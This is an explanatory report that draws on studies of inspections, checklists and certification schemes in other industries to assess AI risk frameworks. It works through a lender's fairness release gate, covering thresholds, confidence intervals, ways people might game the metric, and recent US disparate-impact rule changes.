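Employers' own injury logs can mislead researchers about the effect of inspections, because inspectors often make employers record injuries more fully. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal government heavily fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. A researcher using the logs might have thought that enforcement was making work more dangerous. Levine and colleagues used compensation claims instead, because inspections do not change the incentives to record those. An AI framework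 could also raise the number of incidents a company records. If the hiring company starts asking customers about wrongful rejections, its recorded total will probably rise even as the software improves.

The study is not quite a randomised trial, because Levine and colleagues did not know which firms had been in the lottery and lost. They had to choose comparison firms of similar size from the same industries and regions, so the US Department of Labor rated the paper's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later study of a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The results, published in 2023, were similar. Each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9%.

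These inspectors enforced specific rules and could order repairs and issue fines. Levine points out that the results are therefore also evidence about the rules. If most had been costly and useless, enforcing them would have harmed firms without preventing injuries. An inspector of AI systems with no clear standard to enforce might achieve much less.

Levine also explains why the low injury rates in the federal government's voluntary safety programme are weak evidence that it works. A workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later, injuries will have fallen at some firms by chance, and only those firms can become members. They will appear to have improved because of the programme. Studies of AI certificates could make the same mistake if they look only at companies that passed.

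### What the better results have in common

| Programme | Who checked | Consequence of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist in eight hospitals | Researchers and the data collectors they trained | None | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Checklist in Ontario | Hospitals reported their own use | The public could see low figures | No significant change in deaths or complications |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Larger emission cuts, though studies disagree |
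| Responsible Care | Companies assessed themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | No faster improvement |
| California inspections | Government inspectors | Fines and orders to make repairs | Fewer injuries |

Penalties were not always necessary. The eight hospitals faced none, but they had volunteered and their managers supported the project, which is not true of every organisation that must follow a rule. Local adaptation seems to have helped the hospitals, while California's inspectors got results by enforcing general rules.

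Outside checking best matches the pattern of results. The three programmes with better results had it, while in the other two the people doing the work also reported on it. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where an industry body reportedly reduced the risk of accidents while a government regulator stood ready to step in. But five programmes are too few to establish a rule, and the Nimrod's independent adviser shows that an outsider who doesn't examine the work adds little.

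The evidence that measuring outcomes helps is less direct. The eight hospitals measured their failings first and used the results to decide what to change. In the pollution and injury studies, researchers measured the outcomes afterwards, so these studies can't show whether measuring them helped the companies improve.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI frameworks should borrow from established fields. Its advice is based on long experience in areas such as human rights and online safety, not on measured outcomes. The studies of older industries support the idea, because many of the same incentives exist in AI. The NIST AI RMF, like Responsible Care, lets each company set its own targets and has no penalties. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to ISO 14001, since outsiders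 audit the companies that want a certificate. The Nimrod's history is also a warning for AI developers who write safety cases, because they may be tempted to assume that a new model is safe when earlier ones caused no disaster.

The comparison is weaker for products that change quickly. If an inspector makes a factory put a guard on a saw, the guard will probably still be there next year. But if the hiring company updates its software every month, an auditor who tests one version a year will miss the other eleven. The benefit of an audit might last only until the next update, rather than the five years found for factory inspections, unless the auditor also changes how the company tests its software.

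AI is also more varied than surgery or saws. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI systems have too many uses and ways to go wrong for one set of design rules or performance tests. They prefer flexible rules that require companies to manage their risks under constant human oversight. That may be the only practical approach for a general-purpose model, but Responsible Care was flexible too, and companies could meet its requirements with trivial changes. Coglianese and Crum accept that narrow products can be held to fixed tests. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, could be required to pass the same test as any other brakes. Hiring software is closer to the brakes than to a chatbot, so an inspector could reasonably hold it to a fixed test.

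Harm from AI is often harder to count. Hospitals record deaths, injured workers file claims, and factories must report toxic emissions, but wrongly rejected job applicants seldom know to complain. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Different harms are also hard to add up. Emissions researchers could take their weights for different chemicals from a law on chemical spills. For AI, Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend judging severity by the number of people affected, the gravity of the harm and whether anyone can put it right. These criteria help a company set priorities, but they do not establish how many wrongful rejections are as bad as one leaked medical record.

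Counting is of little use for very rare disasters. Suppose a frontier safety framework halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then:

without the framework: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

with the framework: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

A decade without a disaster is likely whether or not the framework works, so it would be almost no evidence that the framework worked. King and Lenox faced this problem with chemical accidents and studied routine emissions instead. AI researchers can likewise study warning signs, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in tests, but they have to assume that fewer failures mean a lower risk of disaster.

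AI is easier to study than older industries in one respect, because researchers can test two versions of a system on the same cases. Studies of surgical checklists have to compare operations on different patients. A company that uses hiring software can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 applications in an afternoon and compare every decision. Researchers therefore need far fewer cases to learn whether the software has changed, and an outside inspector could repeat the test after every update.

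## How can a risk framework be made to shape a design?

A company can turn the entries in its risk register into release gates, which hold a system back until it passes a stated test or a named person accepts the remaining risk. Leading AI developers use gates for dangerous capabilities, and the method also works for ordinary products. But gates take time, and people can learn to pass them without making the product better.

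### From a register entry to a gate

Suppose an American lender uses an AI model to approve or refuse personal loans and follows the NIST AI RMF. Under Measure 2.11, it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Its risk register contains the entry "Unfair denial: medium risk, monitor." The lender rewrites this entry because any design would satisfy it. The entry doesn't identify who might be harmed, what to measure or which result would be bad enough to act on.

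| Part of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unfair denial | The model refuses women loans that they would have repaid |
| Metric | None | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
| Threshold | "Medium" | At least 0.8 |
| Test | "Monitor" | 10,000 past applications from women and 10,000 from men, for every new version |
| Power to stop the release | Nobody | The chief risk officer |
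| If the model fails | Nothing | Engineers change the design and test again |

The metric is only a rough measure of the harm. The lender would prefer to count the women it wrongly refused, but it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates for everyone.

The lender sets the threshold before anyone runs the test. It lets the chief risk officer stop the release, because the product manager's bonus may depend on the launch date and the people who find a fault often lack the authority to act on it. The officer can waive the gate, but has to record a reason and an end date for the waiver.

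In the first test, the model approves 4,500 women and 6,000 men:

45% / 60% = 0.75

The release stops. The engineers find that the model gives a lot of weight to how long applicants have been in their current job, which counts against women returning from a career break. They have several options:

- replace that input with a measure of how steady the applicant's income has been
- add evidence of reliability that the model lacks, such as rent payments
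- retrain the model on more loans to people who have had career breaks
- lower the score that every applicant needs for approval
- send borderline refusals to a human underwriter
- withdraw the model from this product

Lowering the required score only for women would be quicker, but it would explicitly treat applicants differently because of their sex. In lending law this is disparate treatment, as *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) explains. A lawyer should therefore review the options before the engineers start work.

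The engineers replace the input and add rent payments. The new version approves 4,800 women and 5,800 men:

48% / 58% ≈ 0.83

The new model passes, with 300 more approvals for women and 200 fewer for men. Before releasing it, the lender should check whether it predicts repayment as well as the old one, and who the 200 men are, since some of them may be good borrowers.

The size of the test matters too. With 10,000 applications from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the new ratio runs from about 0.81 to 0.85. With 1,000 from each, it would run from 0.76 to 0.90, so the lender could not be confident that the model had reached 0.8.

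### The record that the test leaves behind

Running the test produces most of the record, much as the start-up's logging tool produced records its developers already wanted. The testing software can save the model's version, the data, the date and the two approval rates. An engineer adds the options the team rejected and why, and the risk officer signs the decision.

Traceability means being able to follow the connections between a rule, a requirement, a test and the code. At the lender, someone could start at Measure 2.11 and find the gate, both test results and the change to the model's inputs, or start from the code and find the failed test linked to the removal of the old input. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.85, it can find every model it released under the old threshold.

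### What a ratio of 0.8 leaves out

The lender borrowed its threshold from the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out for selecting employees. The rule is not the legal test for lending, and it doesn't decide employment cases. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which assess whether chance could explain a difference. An employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity.

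A significance test and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. The lender's new model passes the ratio test at 0.83, but a ten-point gap among 20,000 applications is very unlikely to arise by chance. An employer that selects 9 of 20 women and 12 of 20 men fails the ratio test at 0.75, although a difference of three people could easily arise by chance.

Federal lending law has also moved away from judging lenders by unequal results. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its equal credit rules and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that lenders can still face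 disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws.

Both the federal change and a state rule are now being challenged in court. Two community organisations sued over the federal change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that mortgage lenders have sued to block that state's rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

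Even the employment rule may not last. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the employment commission has asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw the guidelines. The withdrawal does not appear to be complete. A lender that wants a gate at 0.8 will therefore need its own reasons for the number.

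Older lending practice included something closer to design guidance. Watkins and colleagues describe regulators asking for evidence that a lender had chosen the least discriminatory model that still served its business. Engineers have to build and compare several models to provide that evidence, whereas they can meet a ratio with the first model that passes. The 2026 rule weakens the federal reason for making this comparison, but a lender can still make it part of the gate.

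A model can also meet the ratio and still treat good borrowers unfairly. Suppose 8,000 of the women and 8,000 of the men in the lender's test would repay. The new model could approve 4,400 of those women and 5,600 of those men. Among applicants who would repay, it would then refuse 45% of the women and 30% of the men, but its ratio would still be 0.83. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reports that federal agencies considered statistics that account for creditworthiness more appropriate for lending.

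The result also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If a model approves 92% of women and 98% of men, the approval ratio is a comfortable 0.94, but the model refuses women four times as often as men (8% against 2%). The lender should use the approval ratio alongside other measures, including an estimate of how many good borrowers it refuses. It could improve that estimate by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and seeing who repays, though it would lose money on some of them.

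### Guidelines for agile teams

Many software teams use agile methods and release small changes every two or three weeks, so an annual risk review comes too late for most changes. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) assesses all 113 articles of the AI Act and turns those most relevant to a team into 12 guidelines. It attaches each guideline to something agile teams already use, such as the Definition of Done, a list of conditions that work must meet before the team treats it as finished.

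The lender's Definition of Done is a good place for a gate. If it includes "approval ratio of at least 0.8 on the current test", a version that scores 0.75 is unfinished, just like one that crashes. The engineers could show the ratio next to the new features at the sprint review, where the team presents its recent work.

The guidelines are less specific. Under the one for Article 9, teams repeatedly identify, assess and document AI risks. The lender's team could do this by writing "medium risk, monitor" every two weeks. Schrader and colleagues want compliance to be continuous instead of a stage-gate, which is a single check at the end of a phase. But a gate can be continuous if the test runs automatically on every version, because engineers then have to stop only when a version fails.

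Eleven practitioners, mostly coaches and managers, rated the guidelines in a survey and discussed them in interviews averaging half an hour. They gave regular human review of AI outputs a median of 5 out of 5 for both relevance and feasibility. Documenting how AI had influenced the team's work received only 3 for feasibility, and one of those ratings was the survey's only "strongly disagree". One participant thought the guidelines would work only if they "become part of daily work". Schrader and colleagues report that teams under pressure drop separate compliance meetings first.

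The study gathered opinions about the list but did not follow any team using it, and lawyers did not formally check the wording. Two participants noticed that the guidelines mix developing AI with using AI to develop other software. The difference matters because Article 11 concerns documentation of the AI system itself. The lender would not learn how its model treats women by marking which lines of code an AI assistant wrote.

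Human review has a similar weakness if the reviewers don't understand the system. Schrader and colleagues warn that teams without enough training may produce "formally compliant but substantively hollow review records". A reviewer at the lender would need to know, for example, why the ratio can rise when the number of women getting loans doesn't.

### Requirements drawn from a system's documentation

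TERE4AI is an open-source tool that tries to work out what the AI Act requires of a particular system. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model splits the main articles of the Act into individual obligations, permissions and exemptions, and a model from another company checks them.
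2. The language model reads the system's documentation and proposes facts about it, such as its purpose. The tool keeps a fact only if it finds the supporting quotation in the documents.
3. A person can correct the facts, and a fixed set of rules then determines the system's risk level.
4. The language model writes requirements for the system, each citing the parts of the Act behind it.

The researchers tried the tool on software that ranks CVs and software that outlines body parts in medical scans. It produced 250 requirements from five documentation files. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, and a majority judged all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system.

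The experts judged each listed requirement against the passages it cited, so their high ratings don't show whether the tool missed any duties. None of the experts was a lawyer. The researchers did not compare the tool with a simpler method, such as giving the same documents and the Act to an ordinary chatbot.

The experts disagreed about how the Act classifies the medical software. Three classified it as high-risk, as the tool did, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The documentation left most of the relevant facts about both systems unknown, and the tool does not read code. If a developer's description of a system is out of date, the tool may produce well-worded requirements that do not fit the current system.

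TERE4AI makes it easy to trace a requirement to the law behind it, but nobody has tested whether engineers can also trace it to the code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV software named code files, and none of the experts opened those files. A useful next test would be to give developers the requirements and measure what they change.

The tool also leaves some decisions to people. One expert described part of a requirement as "specific and testable", but others found wording that left open how much a company had to do and how anyone would verify it. For a lender in the EU, where credit scoring is a high-risk use, TERE4AI might produce a requirement to test for bias, but someone would still have to choose the metric and threshold. Reviewing the 126 requirements for the CV software would also take 42 hours, at 20 minutes each.

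### One document or a working record with summaries

The lender's engineers, directors and regulators all need to know about the failed test and the repair. If they all read the same document, no one could omit the failure from a separate summary. But engineers also need the code changes and abandoned experiments, which would make the few figures a director needs hard to find. People may also write less frankly if they expect regulators to read every sentence.

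A working record with summaries drawn from it is usually better. Engineers keep the record alongside the code, and software copies the figures into each summary with a link to the original test, so correcting the record also corrects the summaries. Schrader and colleagues recommend short notes attached to code changes, because their participants considered heavy documentation templates the least feasible part of the guidelines.

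Someone may choose only the flattering figures, such as the final 0.83. The lender can prevent this by requiring summaries for directors and regulators to include every failed gate and every waiver. In a firm of five people, one page may be enough for everybody.

### Fixed thresholds or judgment

A fixed threshold is most useful just before a launch, when the people judging a problem also want to finish the project. They will probably judge a result of 0.75 more generously than they would have three months earlier. A threshold also gives a junior engineer something firmer than an opinion to take to a manager.

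But a fixed threshold gives 0.79 and 0.81 opposite results, although the difference may be too small for a test to detect. It can also lead people to ignore harms that are hard to count, such as a refusal letter so confusing that the applicant can't correct a mistake. Judgment can account for both problems, but the original entry was also a judgment, and it didn't change the design.

The lender can combine a fixed threshold with human review. A ratio below 0.8 stops the release, one from 0.8 to 0.9 requires a written review by the risk officer, and a higher one lets the model go ahead if it passes the other tests. The new model, at 0.83, would go to review, where the officer could ask about the 200 men and the women who would have repaid. The lender should also check the threshold periodically. If the officer has waived it for five of the last six releases, either it is set at the wrong level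 or it isn't being enforced.

### Gaming the metric

A team under pressure can raise the ratio without helping any women:

| What the lender does | Women approved | Men approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original model | 4,500 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.75 |
| Refuses 400 more men | 4,500 of 10,000 | 5,600 of 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Discourages 1,000 women it would have refused from applying | 4,500 of 9,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.83 |

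Discouragement is especially hard to spot because people who are discouraged from applying never appear in the data. The 2026 federal rule also narrowed the ban on discouragement to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. According to Rouzer, the earlier protections had stopped lenders from choosing not to market in Black communities.

A team can also repeat a test until it passes. Suppose a model's true ratio is 0.77, with 60% of men approved, and the team tests it on 1,000 random applications from each group. It has about a 19% chance of scoring at least 0.8. If the team draws five separate samples and reports the best result, the chance rises to:

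1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 65%

The lender can make this harder by logging every test, tracking the number of applicants and approvals as well as the ratio, and keeping the test data away from the people who build the model. An outside inspector could also repeat the test, since outside checking accompanied the better results in other industries. These measures add cost, so they make more sense for the most serious harms.

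### Delay and small firms

If the failed test leads to $40,000 of extra work, a lender that makes 200,000 loans a year pays 20 cents per loan, while one that makes 2,000 pays $20. The small lender may also have no other product to sell during the delay. Delay can harm customers too, if the new model would have approved good borrowers whom the existing process refuses.

A small firm may not have enough data for the test either. With 400 applications from women and 400 from men, a measured ratio of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.73 to 0.94. The lender could wait years for enough applications, pool data with similar firms, or ask its software supplier to test the model on a larger set of similar applicants.

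One of Schrader and colleagues' participants thought small teams might follow the guidelines more faithfully because they are closer to the work. In a small team, the person who finds a fault may also be able to stop the release. For organisations with less established routines, Schrader and colleagues recommend starting with responsibilities and risk management and adding the rest later. A small lender could begin with one gate for its most serious harm and automate the test before adding a second gate.
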